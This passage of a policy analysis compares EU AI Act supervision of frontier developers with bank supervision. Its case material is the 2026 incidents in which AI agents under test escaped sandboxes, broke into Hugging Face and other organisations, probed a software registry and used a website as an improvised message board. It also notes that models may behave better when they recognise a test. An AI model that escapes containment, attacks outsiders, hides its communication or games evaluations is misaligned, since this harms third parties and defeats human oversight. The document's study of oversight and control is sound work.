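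The Commission's power over a foreign model provider comes mainly from its control of access to the European market. The strength of that power depends on whether the provider or Europe would suffer more if the provider withdrew. McNeil describes the EU's deep reliance on American software companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a business that has built its products on an American model may have no European substitute of similar quality. In a May 2026 debate, the main political groups in Parliament called for investment in European alternatives, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. More European models would make it easier to ban a foreign one, but they would also give the Commission European companies to protect.

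The EU also wants other governments to share the task. According to Uuk, it renewed its push for a global AI pact in November 2026, after the Democrats had won both chambers of the US Congress. Virkkunen is pursuing this through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, because incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders and, in her view, are likely to happen again.

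## Supervising a whole firm or only a model: the agent incidents of 2026

A banking licence brings the whole bank under supervision. The ECB can examine a bank's loans, computer systems, bonus scheme and products still in development, because losses from any of them could make the bank fail. The AI Act gives developers duties for each model, and it exempts research and testing before the developer puts that model on the market. In the summer of 2026, models under test broke into other organisations' computer systems, and lawyers and the Commission disagree about whether the Act covers what happened.

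The Act focuses on models because it is rooted in product-safety law, an approach that *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) also finds in the AI laws of South Korea and Vietnam. Such law normally starts with the sale, since a faulty product rarely harms the public before it leaves the factory. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) recalls that his organisation, the Future of Life Institute, warned within months of the 2021 proposal that the draft had no answer for models with thousands of uses. Legislators then added rules for models but did not extend supervision to whole companies.

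Lawmakers had reasons not to extend the AI Act's oversight to whole firms. Google also runs a search engine and makes phones, so a supervisor of the whole company would have a say in businesses that have little to do with advanced models. Researchers also need room to try things that they will never sell. Bank supervision, which does cover whole firms, has a gap too, because lending can move to companies that do not take deposits and so need no banking licence.

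### What happened in the tests

In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, and had switched off their usual safeguards because it meant them to stay in the sandbox. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released, which did most of the hacking.

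By 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI had noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised a second alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI conceded in its report of 26 August that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

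Anthropic announced on 30 July that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. KultureGeek reports that a configuration error at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, gave the models real internet access when they should have been working in a simulated network. Anthropic said the attacks used relatively simple techniques.

In her address to the Scientific Panel on 9 October, Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that test models, according to Punto Informatico.

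### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The lawyers' objection rests on the Act's definitions. Zhang Ying's legal commentary in Huxiu, *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), combines three of them. The definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A provider is a company that places such a model on the market. Placing on the market means making the model available in the EU for the first time. If OpenAI had never supplied its stronger model to anyone in the EU, on this reading it was not yet the provider of a general-purpose model, and the duties in Article 55 had not begun. Article 2(8) supports this reading by excluding research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

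The main argument on the other side comes from Article 55 itself, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. If the duty covered nothing before release, the word "development" would add very little. The lawyers can still read it as covering development that continues after release, or as requiring a company to account at release for risks that arose earlier. Neither reading would cover a model that the company never releases.

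Other provisions also blur the line:

- **Notification.** Under Article 52, a company may have to notify the Commission of a model while it is still training it, so at least one duty can begin before release.
- **Real-world testing.** Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were certainly real. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, run to gather data. Neither company intended to test its models on outsiders.
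- **Internal use.** Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that a model may fall under the Act even if the company never releases it to the public. Recital 97 offers some support. It exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that runs part of a commercial service from behind the scenes might therefore be covered. It would be harder to describe a hacking test in this way.
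- **Models already on sale.** The exemption protects only work before release. If GPT-5.6 Sol or the Claude models were on the EU market by then, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to argue that the versions under test were different models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines for model providers make this difficult, because they treat later development of the same trained model as part of one life cycle.

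According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official answered the lawyers' objection by saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

This reading is sensible as policy because it leaves ordinary research alone and covers the tests that hurt outsiders. It is weaker as an interpretation of the text, because the Act defines placing on the market as supplying a model, and the victim of a break-in is not a customer. It would also make the company responsible for assessing the risk of an escape only after the escape, when the assessment could no longer prevent it.

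People familiar with the Commission's plans gave Bloomberg a somewhat different argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This avoids the timing problem because the company's failure would have occurred before the escape, but it depends on the broad reading of "development" in Article 55.

The AI Office could take a narrower route through the other advanced models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell in the EU. Both companies signed the Code, under which providers are expected to take account of incidents and near misses involving similar models. If a company could not contain one model in a test, its claims about how well it controls the others become less convincing. The AI Office could ask about that without settling whether the Act covers the model that escaped. On this basis it could examine the risk assessments of the models on sale,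 but could not order changes to the tests.

No EU court has ruled on any of this. American states have faced the same question, and Huxiu's commentary notes that an Illinois law explicitly regulates development, although the main disclosure duties in the state laws still depend on deployment.

### Which incidents count as serious

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but it may not have been required to. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required the report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Herbosch is a member of the Scientific Panel.

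The doubt arises partly because the Act defines a serious incident by certain kinds of harm from an AI system, such as a death or serious damage to property. The theft of data from another company does not fit easily into that list. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, but a commitment under the Code is not a duty under the Act.

In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had sent the AI Office no formal report about its agents' activity in May on RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had made the case public and claimed that the agents tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim. It had also not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv inferred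 that the company might be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly.

The Commission has tried to make reporting less daunting. It published a template for reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This may help with companies that hesitate out of caution, but it does less about those that do not consider the event serious or have not noticed it.

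### The AI Office's response

Until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the Commission could only ask AI companies to cooperate. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that in May OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not yet produced an offer. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's incidents before they told the public. On 31 July, a Commission official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

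Both companies first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged them insufficient and turned to formal requests for information, Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, drawing on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). She added that her own outlet had not verified the Euronews report. The Commission had not named the recipients of its August requests, but by 9 October the press, including cash.ch in *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, was reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. One subject of the requests was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

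In the same report, Virkkunen said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Her remark was about release, but the damage that summer came from testing.

On Friday 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reported that Virkkunen told journalists about them in Lisbon. She said the Office had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. She admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

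Her admission is awkward for a system that depends on companies to report their own failures. The Office can compare a provider's report with newspaper articles and whistleblowers' accounts, but it receives no regular data from inside the company that would reveal an unreported incident.

KultureGeek reported that each company had received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. Bloomberg's sources dated the questions about the incidents to October, whereas Virkkunen dated the specific questions to November. The two requests may explain the difference.

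A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Some reports had already called the requests an investigation, but as of 4 December the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings.

Proceedings would raise a problem of timing as well as scope. The duties in Article 55 already applied at the time of the break-ins, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The companies could argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct that ended before it gained that power in August. The Commission would have a better case over weaknesses that a company had still not corrected by then.

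### What a bank supervisor would have had

Suppose a bank tests hacking software on its own defences, and the software escapes and breaks into another company. The bank never intended to sell the software. We can give the bank the same dates as OpenAI to see what its supervisors could have done.

EU rules on banks' digital resilience require a bank to separate its test environments from its live systems. The ECB could check this in an ordinary IT inspection before any incident. The AI Office has no comparable inspection for a model developer, and it would first have to argue that the Act applies to the developer's test.

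When staff notice in late May that the software has reached the internet, the bank's Joint Supervisory Team might not hear about it. The team knows the bank's managers and can ask at any time for internal audit reports or the minutes of the risk committee. Banks must also quickly report major IT incidents, but software that reached the internet without causing visible damage would probably not count as one. If the team met the head of IT security that week, it might find out if the subject came up.

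On 27 June, on-call staff let the test continue after an alert. If bank supervisors knew of such an alert, they could send inspectors to read the logs, interview the people on duty, and find out who had the authority to stop the test and whether anyone had told senior management. The AI Office could put the same questions to a provider in writing, and the provider's lawyers would help write the answers.

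After the break-in, the ECB could order the bank to stop such tests until it had repaired its controls. Article 16 of the Single Supervisory Mechanism Regulation lets it require a bank to reduce the risk in its "activities, products and systems", whether or not the software is on sale. It could also raise the bank's Pillar 2 requirement until the repair was finished. The Commission's strongest measure, taking a model off the market, would have no effect on a model that has no customers. The Commission could demand mitigation measures, but only after an evaluation of the model, and only if the Act covers it.

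The agents did much of their work at Hugging Face within 13 hours, too fast for either kind of supervisor to have stopped them. A standing team could have helped during the roughly six weeks between the first warning and the attack.

The comparison also makes bank supervision look better than it is in one respect. The ECB would judge the harm to the victim mainly by its cost to the bank, so if the victim recovered quickly and did not sue, the episode could end up as a minor finding. If the AI Office had a bank supervisor's access and the same purpose, it would learn more about such tests but might still give too little weight to the harm they do to others.

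### Credit Suisse: access without results

The supervisors of Credit Suisse, a globally important Swiss bank, had all this access. The Swiss financial regulator FINMA, which is outside the EU system, supervised the group closely for years. In its own review, published in December 2023, FINMA counted 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022. These identified 382 points on which the bank had to act, 113 of which FINMA rated as high or critical risk. FINMA had also opened a series of enforcement proceedings against the bank.

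The bank continued to have scandals and losses. In the last quarter of 2022 its customers withdrew more than 100 billion Swiss francs, although its capital was above the legal minimum. In March 2023 the Swiss government arranged its takeover by UBS. FINMA concluded that its interventions had not fixed the weaknesses in the bank's strategy and risk management.

The supervisors knew about many of the problems, so more access would not have saved the bank. FINMA partly blamed its limited powers. It cannot fine a bank, and it asked for that power and for rules that make individual senior managers accountable for their areas. The Commission can fine an AI provider but, unlike FINMA, cannot enter the offices of the companies it oversees.

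In December 2024 a parliamentary inquiry found the bank's own management mainly responsible for the collapse, but it also criticised FINMA for granting the bank relief from capital rules in 2017. FINMA had enough information and legal power when it made that decision, and used them in the bank's favour.

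## Proposals to make AI oversight more like bank supervision

The argument for watching a few AI developers closely predates the AI Office's enforcement powers. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) asked how precise the law on advanced AI should be. A principle might require AI systems to be safe, while a rule might prescribe the exact test a developer must run. Banking law has both. Article 73 of the Capital Requirements Directive, which requires sound processes, is a principle, and the 8% capital minimum is a rule.

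Rules give companies certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but take more work to enforce, because someone has to judge each case. Schuett and colleagues recommended starting mainly with principles, closely overseeing how developers follow them, and urgently building up regulators' capacity. They expected regulation to rely more on rules over time. Their advice assumes, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. If those assumptions are wrong, they acknowledge, relying more on rules might be better.

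EU law matches the first part of this advice better than the rest. Article 55 of the AI Act sets out a principle, and the Code adds detail but lets providers set their own criteria. But the AI Office has no duty to review any Model Report, and its safety team had only 38 people when enforcement began. Regulators can judge a company's practices only if they see them, and the Commission learned of some of the summer's incidents from the press. In the second half of 2026, governments, campaigners and a researcher proposed ways to give supervisors more information.

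### Hungary's experts in the laboratory

In October 2026 Hungary published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) made up of EU experts. Technology minister Zoltán Tanács described the proposal in remarks carried by the Hungarian news site 444. The experts would join in while a company was developing and testing a model, assess the risks, and slow or stop the work if they considered them too high. Hungary also wants security clearance for the evaluators and national contact points for when a provider loses control of a model, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that providers would have to accept the evaluators.

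In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, voluntarily committed his company to embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Tanács pointed to similar ideas in a later essay by Amodei but said companies' voluntary promises were not enough.

The nearest banking counterpart is the Joint Supervisory Team, although its members work mostly from the supervisors' offices and visit the bank when needed.

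| | Joint Supervisory Team | Hungary's FAST | Evaluators pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | EU law | New EU law | The company's promise |
| Access to work on unreleased products | Yes | Yes | As far as the company allows |
| Power to stop the work | The ECB has it, the team does not | Yes, as the minister describes it | None in law |

The last row shows the main difference between FAST and bank supervision. A Joint Supervisory Team that wants to stop a bank's activity has to persuade the ECB's Supervisory Board, whose members don't know the bank as well, and the ECB then takes the decision. A FAST expert could act alone and much faster, which matters when agents can do most of their damage in 13 hours.

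On-call staff let OpenAI's test continue after the alert of 27 June. An on-site expert would have had the same evidence and might have made the same mistake. But the expert would have worked for the public, with no stake in finishing the test on time, and could have told the AI Office that day.

A wrong decision to stop could also be expensive, since even a week's pause in a training run that occupies thousands of chips costs the provider a lot of money. One compromise would let the experts order a halt of, say, 72 hours, after which the work could resume unless the Commission confirmed the order. The experts would not have to settle the matter alone, and the provider could challenge the Commission's formal decision in court.

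### Checking what providers declare

In November 2026, three think tanks, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, addressed an open letter to the EU's heads of government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell supported it. According to Uuk, the think tanks argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. They also ask the Commission to follow up its requests for information by using its other powers, which include evaluations, fines and removing models from the market.

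The banking counterpart is less drastic than a team that can order a halt. A bank that knows the ECB can recalculate its figures and read its loan files has a reason to report carefully even in years without an inspection.

The check on computing power would be partly arithmetic. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each completing 10^15 operations a second in practice, performs 10^25 operations in about six days. A developer that ran such a cluster for a month and declared a total just below the threshold for systemic risk would have difficulty reconciling that total with its cloud bills. The AI Office can request those bills from the developer under Article 91, but the article does not cover the cloud company that issued them. The ECB, by contrast, can question a bank's outside suppliers directly.

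Test results are easier to check because the Office can repeat a sample of the tests, provided its staff can draw out the model's full abilities. The EU is gaining some practice on models that anyone can download. According to Magyar Hírlap's *Nagyító alá vette az EU a kínai MI/AI modelleket* (2026), the Commission's Joint Research Centre is examining open Chinese models, and the cybersecurity agency ENISA has begun experimenting with them.

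With closed models, European governments often depend on what companies and the United States choose to disclose. In late 2026 Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had solved some of the mathematical problems behind two new encryption standards. European officials had to judge the danger and calm the public without reliable information, according to Kurir's *AMERIKANCI DRŽE EVROPSKU UNIJU "U MRAKU"*, which relays a Politico report. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, expected Europe to get the key information late. Verifying a Model Report would not have helped, because models that are not on the market do not need one.

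The signatories also want the EU to back an international Technology Stability Board, a Canadian idea. Its name recalls the Financial Stability Board, through which governments and central banks have coordinated financial regulation since 2009. That board's recommendations are not legally binding, so an AI version would probably help governments share information before it could constrain anyone.

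### Safety buffers modelled on Basel III

A supervisor who examines banks one at a time may find each one sound but miss that they have all lent to the same overheated property market. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee therefore added sector-wide measures to its rules in the reforms known as Basel III. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes similar measures for the AI models that companies use internally, for example to write code or do research. It focuses on internal use because companies often use their most capable models internally first, and the law covers this use least.

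His system has three measures. *Effective Compute-at-Risk* (ECAR) estimates how far the damage from a misaligned model could spread:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, with 1 assigned to the most autonomous or most widely used model in the industry.

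In Mehta's worked example, a company trains a research agent with 3 × 10^26 operations. The agent has many tools and a lasting memory but is not allowed to deploy code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but other systems depend on the code it writes, so its reach is 0.15. Multiplying the operations by both numbers gives 3.15 × 10^25 weighted operations.

Because the company has disclosed only some of the agent's tools, the supervisor replaces this figure with one based on the upper end of the plausible range for both factors, 0.85 and 0.25. This gives about 6.4 × 10^25 and puts the agent in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25 in the example. A company that withholds information therefore gets a worse score, much as a bank with an uncertain method has to use more conservative figures.

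*Cumulative Red-Team Hours* (CRTH) measure the time experts have spent attacking the model. Hours count for less if the testers depend on the company or had limited access to the model.

| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside firm under contract | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
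| Government AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The company in the example is 412 hours short of the required 1,000. Its own team would need almost 1,400 more hours to close the gap, while fully independent testers with complete access would need 412. The formula thus encourages companies to use outside testers and give them more access.

The *Alignment Robustness Score* (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers attack it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks. The agent scores 0.62, below the required 0.75, and also falls short on testing, so the company has to restrict the agent's network access, stop it from writing code into the other systems until an independent audit, and keep it from gaining new users or tools.

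These "buffers" are restrictions and extra tests that provide no money to cover damage, so they resemble the qualitative measures in a supervisory review more than they resemble capital. They can become stricter in steps, a useful feature they share with Pillar 2 requirements.

### Whether the metrics could work today

Only parts of the system could be measured now. Companies know roughly how much computing power they used and could count testing hours. But Mehta calls the access weights placeholders and all the thresholds illustrative. There is no agreed table for turning an agent's tools into a score of 0.70. The robustness score needs a standard set of tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in use. Two honest companies could therefore score the same agent quite differently.

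Another problem with the autonomy factor is that it is relative to the rest of the industry. If a rival released a much more autonomous system and the research agent's factor dropped from 0.70 to 0.50, the agent's score would fall from 3.15 × 10^25 to 2.25 × 10^25, even though its abilities hadn't changed. Mehta considers it appropriate that the scale moves with the industry. That may be true for comparing companies, but the agent would be no safer than before, just as a bank's loan doesn't become safer when another bank makes a riskier one.

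The deeper objection is that the industry has no common unit of risk. Operations, hours and a robustness score cannot be added together, and none of them measures harm. Mehta anticipates the charge that his ratios and tiers would look rigorous and give false assurance. He replies that he borrows the function of the Basel tools but not their form, and that his metrics are unfinished. Pilot exercises would have to calibrate them and could prove them wrong.

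This is a good answer for a pilot, but not yet for a binding requirement. Mehta notes elsewhere that banks' risk-weighted assets are also estimates and have still proved useful, but regulators can check those against decades of loan defaults, and they have no such record for robustness scores. Companies would also try to improve their scores without reducing the risk, as banks did with their own models. Mehta would copy the bank regulators' response by using standard scoring tables and publishing both the company's own figure and the standard one. Even a flawed metric could help the AI Office if two companies with similar models reported very different numbers, because the Office would know whom to question.

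The proposal's other half is an early-warning system. Companies, outside testers and researchers would report dangerous capabilities, break-ins and signs of lost control to a government coordinator, a role the AI Office could play in the EU. The coordinator would pass each report to a group of specialists with a response plan agreed in advance. It would also look for patterns that no single company can see, such as a jailbreak that works on two companies' models within the same period.

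The coordinator would also track dependencies that companies share, including cloud providers, training data and testing tools. The models that broke out at Anthropic in the summer did so after a mistake by an outside testing firm. If such a firm works for several developers, one mistake could affect them all. The European Systemic Risk Board does similar work in EU finance, where it monitors the whole system and issues warnings.

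Requirements would tighten when capabilities across the industry advance quickly and relax when progress slows. Basel III has a similar buffer, which regulators can raise when lending grows unusually fast compared with the economy. Mehta admits that banking needed decades of reporting before regulators could measure the links between large banks, and that the equivalent measurements for AI do not exist yet and would first require similar reporting.

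### Closeness, secrets, distance and money

Supervisors who work inside a company may come to share its outlook. American regulators have stationed examiners permanently in the largest banks for years, and in 2009 an internal review at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its staff deferred too much to the banks. On-site examiners can also miss problems. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase, but none in the unit whose trades lost the bank more than $6 billion.

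An official who never meets a company's engineers can easily miss their concerns. To keep supervisors independent without cutting off contact, the ECB replaces the head of each Joint Supervisory Team every few years and usually chooses someone from outside the bank's home country. Mehta suggests disclosing private meetings and requiring officials to wait before joining companies they oversaw. Rotation would be harder for FAST because so few people have the necessary skills.

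Companies also worry that their secrets will leak, and a stolen model could do more damage than a leaked loan file. Security clearance, which Hungary proposes, would reduce this risk but not remove it. The strongest reply is that most checks do not require officials to take secrets away, since an evaluator can test a model on the company's own computers and leave with only the results. Mehta also worries that a government could misuse a safety channel to spy on companies or force them to build in backdoors, a concern banks seldom raise. He would limit by law what officials may do with the data and make the system expire unless legislators renew it.

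Most of the laboratories are in the United States. The EU would need an agreement to send experts there, like those the ECB has with foreign supervisors, and the US government may be reluctant to admit foreign officials to companies it regards as strategic. Without an agreement, the EU could make access a condition of selling in Europe. The US Food and Drug Administration can similarly keep a drug out of the country if the foreign factory refuses an inspection.

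A provider might respond by leaving the EU market. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) reports critics' claim that European rules deter investment and talent, but argues that the real obstacles are underfunding, fragmented markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators without any law requiring it, which makes it less likely that evaluators would drive them away. However, those promises are not evidence that they would accept an official who can halt their training runs. If they did leave, Europe would lose their products but remain exposed to attacks that their models made possible.

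The cost depends mainly on how constant the presence would be. Keeping one expert on duty day and night takes about five people, so covering 15 providers would take 75, slightly more than the AI Office now has in its safety and compliance teams together. At the ECB's likely staff costs, this would cost roughly €23 million to €34 million a year, or about €2 million per provider if the companies paid. That is small for a company with billions in revenue, though it could matter to a newcomer. Recruiting enough qualified people would probably be harder than covering the cost.

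### What present law allows

| Aim | What the Commission can do now | What needs new legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Check providers' claims | Demand records and test the model | Questioning cloud companies directly |
| Put experts in the laboratory | Appoint experts for one evaluation, with deep access to the model | A standing team that providers must admit |
| Stop dangerous work | Restrict or withdraw a model on the market | A clear power to halt work on an unreleased model |
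| Introduce safety buffers | Invite providers to report the figures, or seek their inclusion in a revised Code | Binding minimum scores |
| Charge providers for supervision | Nothing | An annual fee |

The open letter's proposals therefore need the least new law, and most of them depend on staff and on the Commission's willingness to use its powers. Hungary's plan needs the most new law, but the Commission could achieve part of it by making providers' commitments binding under Article 93. Anthropic and OpenAI could offer, as commitments, the evaluators they have already promised. A provider might dispute that evaluators count as a measure to reduce a risk, but it would be unlikely to do so after volunteering them.

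A power over unreleased models would also raise the question of whether the EU treaties allow it. The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise the internal market, and a model that nobody sells is barely part of that market. The best argument for allowing it is that a model that breaks into European companies' computer systems disrupts the market even if nobody can buy it. Legislators would have to make that argument in the text of the law, because a provider would test it in court.

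Legislation need not take very long. The amending regulation of 2026 went from proposal to entry into force in about eight months, though it partly postponed duties, which is easier to agree on than adding them. Support for Hungary's plan is uncertain. According to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, several EU ministers called for an international agreement at their 1 December meeting, while Germany's minister stressed the need to catch up with the leading developers. Finland and Estonia had earlier asked for an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, which is closer to the open letter than to FAST.

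National governments would also have to supply some of the staff, as they do for the Joint Supervisory Teams, but so far they have been slow to do their part under the AI Act. In November, 15 months after the deadline, 16 of the 27 member states had not formally named a national authority for the Act, the Greek news site ot.gr reported. Ten had made only a provisional choice, and six, including Hungary, had made none.
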